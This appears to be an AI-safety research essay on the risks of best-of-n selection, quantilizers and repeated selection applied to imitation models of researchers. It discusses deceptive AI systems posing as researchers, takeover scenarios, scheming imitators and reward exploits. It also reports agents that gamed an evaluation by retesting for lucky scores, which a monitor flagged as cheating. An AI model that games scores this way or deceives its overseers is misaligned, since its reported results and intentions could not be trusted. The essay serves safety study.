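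One reply is that a big conceptual idea usually contains smaller claims that someone can test. For example, a proposal to catch a dishonest AI system with a second system assumes that the second system can detect lies. Researchers can train a model to lie about known facts and test whether the second system detects the lies, then repeat the test with lying models that are more capable than the second system. Other claims may be mathematical. Taylor proved limits on the harm a quantilizer can do, and a proof checker could verify those proofs, although it couldn't show that the base distribution is safe.

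Li and Chen give some support to this reply. They reconstructed how eight research ideas in machine learning and language processing developed, using the researchers' own explanations. In every case, the decisive change was to one part of the idea, and a specific result or paper prompted it. Researchers in these fields seem to improve ideas piece by piece in response to evidence. But eight cases from experimental fields are weak evidence about arguments whose central claim concerns future systems.

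The strength of such a filter depends on how many bad proposals have a flaw in a part that can be tested. Suppose that 90% do, that the tests catch every such flaw, and that good proposals always pass. In the running example, the pool would shrink from 10,000 proposals to about 1,009, of which 10 are good, so reviewers would have about a tenth as many to read. Repeating the tests would not remove any of the 999 bad proposals left, because all their flaws are in parts that nobody can test.

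## How much selection can an imitator undergo before it stops being safe?

An emulated researcher might make a harmful proposal, such as an experiment with a hidden danger or a convincing argument for trusting an untrustworthy AI system. A faithful emulation makes such proposals as rarely as the researcher does, but if the filter scores them highly, they will be more common among the selected proposals. The number of samples limits how much more common they can become.

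### Why best-of-*n* multiplies any risk by at most *n*

Let *h* be the probability that a single draw is harmful. Best-of-*n* can return a harmful proposal only if at least one of the *n* draws is harmful. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ, which is at most *nh* by the union bound. Best-of-*n* therefore returns a harmful proposal at most *n* times as often as a single draw does. If one proposal in a million is harmful and *n* is 1,000, the selected proposal is harmful at most one time in 1,000.

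The proof makes no assumption about the filter, so the bound holds even if the filter gives every harmful proposal the top score. If scores are unrelated to harm, the winner is harmful with probability *h*, as if there had been no selection. The bound also covers harms of different sizes, because the winner's harm can't exceed the total harm in the pool. The expected harm is therefore at most *n* times that of a single draw.

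Unlike a maximizer that searches all possible texts, best-of-*n* can return only what the base distribution produces. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-*n*'s ability to find a rare exploit depends on how often the exploit appears and how many samples the operator draws.

The KL divergence, the usual measure of selection, gives a much weaker guarantee because it is an average, which can stay moderate while a few outputs become far more likely. Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, but a different procedure with the same divergence could return a one-in-a-million output 48% of the time. The Rényi divergence has a parameter that, when raised, gives more weight to the largest increases in probability. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives this divergence for best-of-*n*. As the parameter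 grows, the divergence approaches ln *n*, the logarithm of the largest factor by which best-of-*n* can raise an output's probability.

The bound applies to each choice separately. An operator who selects one of 1,000 proposals for each of 1,000 problems has drawn a million proposals, and the chance that at least one selected proposal is harmful could be as high as 63%.

### Harmful proposals must be much rarer than good ones

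A 95% chance of a good idea takes 3/*p* draws, which makes the bound on harm 3*h*/*p*. The bound therefore depends on how rare harmful proposals are compared with good ones. In the running example, one proposal in 1,000 is good, so the operator makes 3,000 draws.

| Harmful proposals in the base distribution | Highest possible chance that the winner is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
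| 1 in 100,000 | 3.0% |
| 1 in a million | 0.30% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.03% |

If the researcher had a good idea only once in a million proposals, the operator would need three million draws. Harmful proposals that occur once in a million would then be as dangerous as those in the first row. So emulating a researcher who has good ideas more often makes the procedure safer, provided the researcher doesn't also have harmful ideas more often.

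A separate safety filter can lower *h*. If it independently rejects 99% of harmful proposals, the bound falls from *nh* to *nh*/100, and the operator can draw 100 times as many samples at the same risk. But the risk still grows with *n*. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a procedure that discards outputs a safety model rejects and returns the highest-scoring output that remains. They prove that if the unsafe outputs that pass have a heavier tail of scores than the safe ones, the probability of an unsafe choice approaches 1 as *n* grows, however small the safety model's false positive rate.

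The operator also has to know *h*, and confirming a rate below one in a million would mean checking about three million samples for harm.

### What Taylor proved about quantilizers

Taylor's quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the base distribution, has a similar guarantee. It makes no output more than 1/*q* times as likely as the base distribution does, so its expected harm is at most 1/*q* times as high. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, has at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution. Setting *q* to 1/*n* gives the same limit as best-of-*n*.

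Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal under this kind of limit. Suppose the operator will accept at most a tenfold increase in expected cost but doesn't know which outputs are costly. If a procedure makes some output more than ten times as likely, and that output is the only costly one, the expected cost rises more than tenfold. The operator must therefore ensure that no output becomes more than ten times as likely. The procedure with the highest expected score under that rule makes the top-scoring output ten times as likely, then the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. That happens after the top 10%, so the result is a 0.1-quantilizer.

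Best-of-*n* comes close to this optimum. If scores follow a bell curve, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 scores 3.37 standard deviations above the mean on average, compared with 3.24 for best-of-1,000. An operator could approximate the quantilizer by drawing 100,000 proposals and picking at random from the top 100. The pool would contain 100,000*h* harmful proposals on average, and even if all of them reached the top 100, the chance of picking one would be at most 1,000*h*. But this method takes 100 times as many samples as best-of-1,000 and raises the average score by only 0.13 standard deviations.

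These guarantees depend on how safe the base distribution is. MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly in repeated decisions, where the factors can multiply, and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

### Which assumptions favour quantilizing

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) focuses on the last weakness. Carey treats an action's true performance as its score plus a hidden benefit or loss that the score leaves out. He assumes that the average hidden loss under the base distribution is at most *k*, because a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions should still show it in the demonstrations. He then asks which strategy has the best worst-case performance under these assumptions.

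| Assumption about hidden effects | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits are at most *c*, losses have no limit | Quantilize | Quantilizer's average score − *k*/*q* − *c*(1 − *q*)/*q* |
| Losses are at most *c*, benefits have no limit | Maximize or imitate, whichever guarantees more | Highest score − *c*, or base average score − *k* |
| Neither has a limit | Imitate | Base average score − *k* |

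When losses are at most *c*, a maximizer can lose no more than *c*, and a partial move towards maximizing doesn't improve the guarantee.

When benefits and losses are both unlimited, the base distribution may be acceptable only because enormous benefits offset enormous losses, and only exact imitation keeps that balance. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 does a million units of hidden good and another one in 1,000 does a million units of hidden harm. The average effect is zero. A procedure that doubles the frequency of the harmful proposals and never picks the beneficial ones loses 2,000 units on average, and the loss could be any size if the two effects were larger.

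By Carey's theorems, quantilizers keep their safety guarantee when losses have no upper limit, as long as the average loss under the base distribution is small, but lose it when hidden benefits have no upper limit. The objection in one comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden cost has no upper limit, is therefore mistaken.

Hidden benefits are probably large in research, because a few ideas are worth far more than the rest and filters overlook some of them. The factor-*n* bound on harm still holds, since it doesn't depend on benefits. But the operator no longer has any assurance about net value, because selection may discard breakthroughs that the filter undervalues while making harmful proposals more common.

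### A best amount of selection

If the operator can estimate *k*, the same reasoning gives a best pool size. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, hidden effects are never beneficial, and the average hidden loss *k* is 0.001 standard deviations of the score. For example, one proposal in a million might do 1,000 standard deviations of damage. The guaranteed performance of best-of-*n* is the expected top score minus *nk*.

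| Number of draws, *n* | Expected top score | Worst-case hidden loss | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.01 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.10 | 2.41 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 10.00 | −6.15 |

The guarantee is highest at about 300 draws, where it is 2.6. If harm were ten times rarer, the best number of draws would be about nine times as large, but the guarantee would rise only to 3.2. An operator who is unsure of the risk therefore gives up little by keeping the pool small if value follows a bell curve, but would give up more if value had a heavy tail.

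### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a score that a maximizer could exploit. In the first, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line quickly, but was scored for being far to the right. In the second, a hopping robot had to stay up and move forward, but was scored for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game with the ordinary game score, but the designer didn't want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely.

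The quantilizers learned to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, with cutoffs ranging from the top half to the top hundredth. Carey compared them with a model that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning system trained to maximize the score.

The maximizer exploited the score in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers outperformed the maximizer on all three. The quantilizer that used the top 1% of demonstrations also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

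The theory had predicted the best result for pinball, the only task of the three where hidden effects could not be beneficial. A shortage of data could explain the poor result. Carey had only 380 pinball games to learn from, compared with 3,835 demonstrations for the robot, and the top 1% of 380 is about four games. Best-of-*n* doesn't reduce the training data in this way, because it selects among the outputs of a model that is already trained.

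### Do power and danger rise together?

Adam Jermyn concludes in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful. A single sample from a model of good people is unlikely to help take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry, because both are improbable under the base distribution. Drawing many samples makes both more likely. The samples may include a biologist more capable than anyone alive, whose invention makes engineered pandemics easier. They may also include a deceptive AI system pretending to be a biologist.

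The running example supports him if the filter gives harmful proposals the top scores. As long as *n* is well below 1/*p*, the pool has about an *np* chance of containing a good proposal and about an *nh* chance of containing a harmful one. Both chances grow in proportion to *n*, so selection doesn't improve the ratio between them. Once the pool almost certainly contains a good proposal, more samples mainly add risk.

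The trade-off is worse still when quality is a matter of degree. Jermyn observes that *n* samples provide only log *n* bits of selection. Each extra bit requires twice as many samples, which doubles the bound on harm. If quality follows a bell curve, going from 1,000 samples to 2,000 improves the expected best idea by only 0.2 standard deviations. If quality follows a power law with a tail exponent of 2, the same doubling makes the best idea about 41% more valuable.

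But *nh* is an upper limit, and the risk reaches it only if the filter favours harmful proposals. A proof checker, for example, doesn't score a proof higher for being dangerous. A filter like that can raise the chance of a good result a thousandfold while barely changing the chance of a harmful one. Jermyn's argument is strongest where the qualities that make a proposal score well also make it dangerous, as with a plan that works by giving its author a great deal of power.

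One reply to the post accepts much of the argument but argues that quantilizers were meant to be safer than maximizers, not safer than the imitators they sample from, and only when the base distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. An operator who would otherwise train a system to maximize research quality should therefore compare the risk of best-of-*n* with the risk of that system, which has no factor-*n* limit. The reply also treats the statistical trade-off as less important than the possibility that the training distribution was never safe.

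### Unlikely worlds and text by future AI systems

Wentworth describes a similar limit for models prompted to write future research. Suppose a model is prompted to write his 2050 post. If it predicts well enough to conclude that an AI system will have taken over by then, its most likely output is text written by that system, posing as Wentworth and trying to bring about the takeover. The model has to extrapolate far enough to produce new ideas but not so far that it predicts the takeover, and nobody knows how wide that range is.

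The operator could instead condition the model on no takeover happening. If the model assigns a 1-in-32 chance to humanity surviving advanced AI, this takes 5 bits of selection. Wentworth thinks that a few bits may be manageable, but if the chance is one in a million, it takes 20. The most likely ways to survive might then be nuclear war, an asteroid or something stranger, and almost none of them involve researchers working undisturbed for decades.

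His argument uses the same arithmetic as the factor-*n* bound. If we condition on an event of probability *P*, any other event becomes at most 1/*P* times as likely, so 5 bits allow a factor of 32 and 20 bits a factor of about a million.

A commenter on the post replies that a condition can be unlikely without requiring much optimization. If each day has an even chance of rain, a particular sequence of wet and dry days over a month has a probability of about one in a billion, which is 30 bits. A model can easily simulate that month, and nothing about it is dangerous. The commenter suggests conditioning on weather that affects elections and leads to strict regulation of AI, but concedes that the model might instead predict that a powerful AI system was controlling the weather. The condition helps only if it reduces the probability of a dangerous AI system faster than it reduces the probability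 of the whole world.

Counting bits therefore gives the worst case, and the actual danger depends on what is being selected for. Best-of-*n* can avoid much of Wentworth's problem, because the operator can ask for an hour's work on a present-day problem without mentioning the future. A smaller version remains if the model assigns some probability to a document under a researcher's name secretly being the work of an AI system. If that probability is one in 10,000, a pool of 1,000 proposals has about a 10% chance of containing one written as an AI system would write it, and that proposal may well be selected if such text is unusually polished.

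### Selecting for persuasion

A proposal can score well because it is right or because it is convincing, and a reader who can't check its claims has trouble telling which. Suppose a reader's score is the sum of a proposal's quality and its persuasiveness, which are independent and normally distributed, and that persuasiveness has twice the standard deviation of quality. The highest-scoring of 1,000 proposals will on average be 2.9 standard deviations above the mean in persuasiveness (about the top 0.2%) but only 1.45 in quality (about the top 7%). This happens even though the emulated researcher isn't trying to persuade or deceive anyone, because picking the highest score selects for persuasiveness as well as quality.

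The damage can be worse when the most persuasive proposals are also the worst. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs, each scored 60% on true quality and 40% on an irrelevant feature.

| Output | Probability | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
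| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The example is about training a model on such a score, but it also applies to best-of-*n*. A and B together make up 98% of outputs, and the score correctly ranks A above B. But it wrongly ranks C, the other 2%, highest. With four samples, average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.84, because the winner is usually A. With ten samples, C wins 18% of the time, close to the factor-*n* limit of 20%. With 100 samples, C wins 87% of the time, and average quality falls to 0.47.

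Softer selection limits this effect. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves that, under one softened rule, the average amount by which the winner's score overstates its value stays bounded as the pool grows, while under best-of-*n* it grows without bound in the same model. Sriraman and Block's variant penalizes candidates that are too unlikely under the base distribution. That penalty may also fall on the rare good ideas the operator is looking for.

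One advantage of a calibrated emulation is that the most persuasive of its 1,000 proposals is about as persuasive as what the researcher would write one time in 1,000. Readers have experience resisting human persuasion at that level, but not text from a system that training has made as persuasive as possible.

### Does the case for imitation survive selection?

Cohen and Hutter defend imitation on the grounds that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans who gained it would then accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and training penalizes poor imitations.

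Most of the six opposing arguments Cohen and Hutter examine describe a part of the imitator that comes to pursue its own ends. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that accurate prediction may require a part that decides what to think about, and that this part might seek power to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part's choices have only affected a computation that ends once the prediction is made, so it has no reason to adopt a more complicated model in which those choices affect the outside world.

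Yudkowsky also argued that a model able to imitate human planning must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that it needs only the imperfect planning that humans do, and that working out a plan to predict a person is different from carrying it out. The researcher David Krueger worried that an imitator might learn to pursue a goal perfectly, because that is simpler to describe than pursuing it as a human would. Cohen and Hutter answer that an advanced predictor should notice that humans don't behave that way.

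Paul Christiano argues that a model's hypotheses about the world could contain intelligent beings who feed it accurate predictions until a well-timed error would serve them. Cohen and Hutter consider this a more complicated explanation of the data than the world itself. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model might imitate well during training only so that it can act differently later. Cohen and Hutter reply that the scheming part of the model would do nothing during training except approve the imitation, so training would tend to replace it with something simpler or more useful. They admit that this reply is not conclusive and that some model designs complicate it.

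Cohen and Hutter's reply to the writer Gwern Branwen is the most relevant to selection. Branwen imagined a model that infers it is writing the story of an AI takeover and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of that author would describe a takeover without including a plan that works.

The same reply applies to a pool of 1,000 stories or research proposals if the emulation is calibrated. Scientists around the world already write far more than 1,000 proposals a day, and other people choose among them. Picking the best of 1,000 from a calibrated emulation should therefore be no more likely to cause a catastrophe than ordinary science. The assumption of calibration is the weak point of this argument, because selection can also amplify things the model does that the person never would.

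*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines that weakness. Developers often train a model to maximize a reward while limiting its KL divergence from an imitator. Because an imitator usually gives a little probability to things people never do, a system can have a small KL divergence from the imitator but an infinite one from the person.

Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives simpler ones more weight. One hypothesis is that the person will behave normally until some unprecedented event and then do whatever maximizes the reward. Until the event happens, this fits the data exactly as well as the hypothesis that the person will always behave normally. If it takes 20 more bits to describe, it keeps about a millionth as much weight, however much data the imitator has seen. After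 such an event, choosing the best of 1,000 samples would select the reward-maximizing behavior at most about one time in 1,000, but choosing the best of a million could select it more often than not. As the imitator sees more data, the simplest event that hasn't yet happened becomes more complex, but only extremely slowly.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, a now outdated language model. The model played a teacher talking to a student, and reinforcement learning rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a middling reward. With a limit of 10 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher was silent much of the time, and with 20 nats it was almost always silent. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to those of the 10-nat version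 85% of the time.

A limit of 10 nats on divergence from the imitator lets a system always do something that the imitator does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps responding with silence. Training had therefore found a simple behaviour to which the imitator assigned too high a probability. This shows that an imitator's rare outputs can include behaviour that people almost never show. Best-of-*n* reaches the same divergence at about 60,000 samples, but the experiment used reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that best-of-*n* would have the same result.

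*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, describes a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person for help, which it needs less and less often. As long as the set includes the true model, the imitator is never more likely than the person to take a given action. Best-of-*n* would then return a harmful proposal at most *n* times as often as the real researcher would write one. Nobody yet knows how to build this imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend approximating it with a handful of models when a catastrophe is possible.

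The same caution would make good ideas rarer, because plausible models of a researcher probably differ most in the probabilities they assign to unusual proposals. If three models assign a good idea probabilities of one in 1,000, one in 5,000 and one in 100,000, the cautious imitator produces it with a probability of at most one in 100,000. If the first model is right, the operator needs at least 100 times as many samples to find the idea as they would need from that model. Using the cautious imitator to find the idea is then safer only if it reduces the probability of harmful proposals by a larger factor than that of the good idea.

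## What changes when the winners are fed back and selected again?

One round of best-of-*n* makes any output at most *n* times as likely as it would be without selection. If the operator builds on the winner and selects again, these limits multiply, so *k* rounds can make a particular sequence of outputs up to *n*ᵏ times as likely. Ten rounds of best-of-10 allow a factor of up to ten billion, while a single round of best-of-100 uses the same 100 draws and allows a factor of at most 100.

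An operator can feed winners back in three ways. Choosing each next step in a line of research builds up optimization in the record of the work. Putting winning ideas into the prompt for new samples builds it up in the prompt, and training the model on them builds it up in the model itself.

### Choosing each next step

Suppose an emulated researcher works on a project for ten days. Each day, the operator draws ten versions of that day's work, keeps the highest-scoring one and adds it to the project's record. The emulation continues from that record the next day. The probability of a complete record is the product of the ten daily probabilities, and selection can raise each of them tenfold.

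This kind of selection produces large gains with little writing. If a project's value is the sum of ten independent, normally distributed daily contributions, and the filter scores each one perfectly, choosing the best of ten samples each day gains 4.87 standard deviations of project value. Choosing the best of a million complete projects gains the same amount, but daily selection takes only as much writing as ten projects. Beirami and colleagues note that selecting block by block effectively scores an exponentially large number of complete texts.

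The KL divergence grows too. *CoDe* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives an upper limit of the one-round figure times the number of rounds. For ten rounds of best-of-10 the limit is 14.0 nats, compared with 3.6 for a single best-of-100. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports such limits for a language model that chose among candidates for each short block of text. The limit was 2.9 nats with 2 candidates per block and 27.7 with 16. A single best-of-*n* would need about three trillion samples to reach 27.7 nats. Going from 2 candidates to 4 improved the score about twice as much as going from 8 to 16, although it added less to the limit.

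Steps that are each ordinary for the researcher can add up to a plan the researcher would never make. Suppose the researcher has a 10% chance each day of dropping a test that might contradict the hypothesis. If the days are independent, the chance of dropping a test on all ten days of a project is one in ten billion. But if the filter selects for reports without awkward results, a pool of ten versions has a 65% chance each day of containing one with a dropped test, and the chance of dropping a test on all ten days rises to 1.4%. With 30 versions a day, the ten-day chance is 65%. Someone who compared any single day's work with the researcher's usual habits would find nothing odd.

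A real researcher would probably notice the pattern after a few days and put the tests back. A calibrated emulation would do so just as often, but the filter would discard those versions. After several rounds, the record may be unlike any situation the researcher faced, so the training data would provide little evidence of what the researcher would do next. The emulation still tries to imitate the researcher at each step, but the filter determines the direction of the project.

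### A slightly lucky human

A scheme by Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for learning systems, repeats this kind of selection every hour. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains it in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* (2021). A person and an AI system share a keyboard, and at each step the system either acts or lets the person act. The person regularly reports how likely she is to succeed or fail over various periods if she gets no more help. The system learns to predict what she would do and how her reports would change afterwards.

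In Byrnes's example, she is 99% confident of avoiding an irreversible disaster in the next hour. If she is well calibrated, her own behaviour carries a risk of at most 1%. The system draws five versions of her next hour and picks the one it expects to leave her most optimistic about eventual success. This raises the maximum risk to 5%, so the system takes over only if it can show that the likely benefits outweigh the extra risk. After an hour it repeats the procedure.

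The discussion under the post is about whether such a system counts as aligned with the person. Byrnes argues that an exact copy of a person should count, and that a system selecting mildly from the person's behaviour is much the same, though confidence in it might fall as selection gets stronger. A commenter agrees that mild selection is safe because it gives "a slightly 'lucky' human-imitation", but warns that repeated selection can soon produce an unaligned intelligence that acts by choosing human-like steps that serve its own purposes. Selecting once among long-term plans is less prone to this. In the ten-day example, choosing the best of 10 complete projects could make ten dropped tests at most ten times as likely.

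The commenter adds that Kosoy's scheme avoids the problem, as she had pointed out, because it relies on the person's own estimate of long-run value. Suppose the person has a 40% chance of succeeding alone. The system acts only when it expects this chance to rise, after allowing for the added risk of disaster. If the estimates are accurate, the chance of success never falls on average from one hour to the next, so it stays at 40% or more however often the system acts. The hourly limit on risk doesn't ensure this, because it applies to each hour's work separately and ignores the effect on the final outcome. A 5% risk every hour would make disaster almost certain within 100 hours.

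However, few people can say how likely they are to solve an open problem, and selecting steps by how optimistic the person is afterwards favours steps that make the person overconfident. Kosoy's scheme counts manipulation of the person as failure and uses the person's reports of short-term risk to limit the probability of that failure, so it still depends on those reports being well calibrated.

Byrnes has a different doubt. He argues that to predict how an idea will turn out, the system must already have had the idea and worked through its consequences. He thinks this requires a system that sets itself subgoals and plans its own thinking, and that such a system is dangerous by default. Kosoy replied that she agreed this kind of learning is needed and was trying to formalize it, but that it didn't invalidate her approach. If Byrnes is right, a filter that can judge long-run value may be harder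 to make safe than the imitator whose ideas it filters.

### Using winners as prompts

An operator can also show the model the best ideas so far and ask for new ones, much as researchers read the best recent papers before planning their own work. The model doesn't change, so starting again with the original prompt removes all the accumulated selection. A calibrated emulation would still write what the researcher would write after reading the winners. But after many rounds, the winners could include texts that no researcher would normally encounter, such as an argument that has won repeatedly because it is persuasive.

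*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of feedback on two problems, training a small language model faster and finding a better way to teach a model to solve mathematics problems. A language model proposed ideas, and an automated system wrote the code and ran the experiments. In each new round, the model was asked for some variants that combined the strengths of successful ideas and some ideas that were unlike a random sample of earlier ones. Variants made up half the requests at first, and their share grew.

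With GPT-5 on the first problem, this search clearly beat best-of-*n* when both had tried 160 or 240 ideas. Across all the models, the best recipe cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the best human solution took about 2.1 minutes. On the mathematics problem, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course. The small lead over the student could come from selection, because 69.4% is the highest of hundreds of scores.

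With more rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 soon levelled off. Sonnet found that a simpler training rule worked better in this setting, reached its best result two rounds after the start, and kept using that rule from then on.

Feedback can also spread an exploit. During early development, models changed the network several times in a way that leaked the words it had to predict. Si and colleagues changed the evaluation to prevent this. Without that fix, such an idea could have received an excellent score, and the search would have generated variants of it.

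### Training the model on winners

Training on winners moves the optimization into the model's weights, so a new prompt cannot remove it. Gui and colleagues note that a model trained to predict best-of-*n* winners would, with enough data, produce each output in a single draw as often as best-of-*n* selects it. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) repeats this step. The best of *n* draws from such a model is equivalent to the best of *n*² draws from the original, and *M* rounds are equivalent to best-of-*n*ᴹ. Twenty rounds of best-of-2 are therefore equivalent to choosing the best of about a million draws, although each comparison involves only two outputs.

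If one proposal in a million is harmful at the start and the filter gives harmful proposals the top score, they would make up 65% of the model's output after those twenty rounds. Real training won't follow this calculation exactly. A proposal that never appears among the samples can't be selected, although the model may still learn to write it if it resembles the winners.

Google DeepMind used a version of this method to train its Gemma 1.1 models. In experiments, the reward kept rising while the model moved steadily away from its starting point. The operator doesn't have to choose the total amount of selection in advance, which is convenient but leaves no natural place to stop. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round can only make the model as good as best-of-*n* sampling from the original, which is a reason to run more rounds.

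After ten rounds of best-of-2, the KL divergence from the original version is 5.9 nats, the same as for best-of-1,024. Each round diverges from the previous version by only 0.19 nats, so adding up the rounds gives 1.9 nats and understates the total change.

After one mild round of training on the winners, the model imitates the researcher's better proposals, but after many rounds it imitates whatever the filter selects for. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-*n* is already the solution to a reinforcement learning problem in which the reward depends on an output's rank and the penalty for leaving the base distribution weakens as *n* grows. An operator who keeps training on winners is therefore gradually building a system shaped by reinforcement learning, which imitation was meant to replace.

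Si and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning improved only the average idea, although in theory repeated training on winners should improve the best ideas too. They trained Qwen3-30B on the results of its own ideas. Over 40 rounds on the mathematics problem, average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, counting failed experiments as zero, but the accuracy of the best idea in each round showed no clear upward trend.

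The model had learned to favor safe ideas. On the other problem, two simple ideas made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first batch and 119 of 128 after 68 rounds. All other ideas fell from 77 to 9, so an operator looking for one of them would need more than eight times as many samples. The model also wrote much less reasoning before each idea.

Failed experiments probably explain much of this. If a simple idea always runs and reaches 50% accuracy, its average reward is 0.50. A more complex idea that reaches 65% but runs only half the time averages 0.33, since failed runs score zero, so training favours the simple one. Best-of-*n* would keep the complex idea whenever it ran. Si and colleagues briefly tried rewarding longer reasoning, penalizing similar ideas and showing the model earlier results, but saw no clear gains.

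*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) notes that in the same experimental framework, best-of-*n*, search and reinforcement learning all optimize the same score but use it differently. Researchers can also train a model specifically for use with best-of-*n*. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, a model trained this way learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, and produces more variety as *n* grows.

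### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that use this kind of feedback for safety research. The work came from an Anthropic fellowship programme. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to reduce ten failures in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and power seeking.

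Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature and a ranking of the methods tried so far, proposed a new method and trained the small model with it for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's results and code, so they built on the winners.

For each failure, the researchers hid one more benchmark from the agents, and in all ten cases the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on it. They also ran Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents difficult conversations to provoke bad behaviour in another. They did not use Petri scores to choose any of these methods. The final methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimized only one benchmark,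 the improvement did not generalize. Repeated selection can produce real progress on failures that researchers can measure in several ways.

The methods the agents found also seem to have weakened instruction following. A check rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability, but on instruction following it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The final methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but a drop in every case suggests a real decline that the check was too coarse to detect.

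A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent deliberately exploited the winner's curse by retesting the same model in the hope of a lucky score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its ranking, and it was a lucky retest of a method that already worked.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the highest of about 150 noisy scores, compared with only about four human ideas per failure. If the scores of human and machine ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average.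 Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison and acknowledge that the strongest researchers might have done better.

They also started 30 runs from human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. The agents tended to converge on one approach, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique, so one might expect human ideas to add variety. Two extra agents had to propose methods that another model judged novel. In the Petri audits, the resulting method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

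In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model reached a Petri score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The search was optimizing the Petri score itself, so the audit was no longer an independent check.

Neither these agents nor the models Si and colleagues used imitate a particular person. The experiments therefore give evidence about how feedback affects ideas and scores, but they cannot show how long a faithful emulation would remain safe under repeated selection.

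### Limiting repeated selection

One safeguard is to set a selection budget for the whole project instead of for each step. If one output in a million is harmful and the operator accepts a risk of one in 1,000, the total selection factor must not exceed 1,000, or about 10 bits, however many rounds the operator runs. The table compares ways to use 10 bits when a project's value is the sum of independent, normally distributed parts and the filter is perfect.

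| Selection | Gain (standard deviations of project value) | Writing needed (complete projects) |
|---|---|---|
| One choice among 1,024 complete projects | 3.25 | 1,024 |
| Two rounds of best-of-32 | 2.93 | 32 |
| Five rounds of best-of-4 | 2.30 | 4 |
| Ten rounds of best-of-2 | 1.78 | 2 |

Selecting at every step saves computation but uses a safety budget inefficiently. Two rounds of best-of-32 achieve 90% of the gain of a single choice while generating 1/32 as much text. Cohen and colleagues showed that such a budget limits departures from the emulation, but not from the researcher being emulated.

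Another safeguard is to draw fresh samples from the original model with the original prompt. Ten separate rounds of best-of-10 then carry at most 100 times the risk of a single draw, because the risks add up instead of multiplying. An operator who needs to build on a winner can give the original model a short summary of it to continue from. The summary still reflects some of the earlier selection, so it counts towards the budget, but it leaves out most of the details that might have helped the winner exploit the filter. An operator who trains on winners should keep a copy of the original model and measure divergence from that copy.

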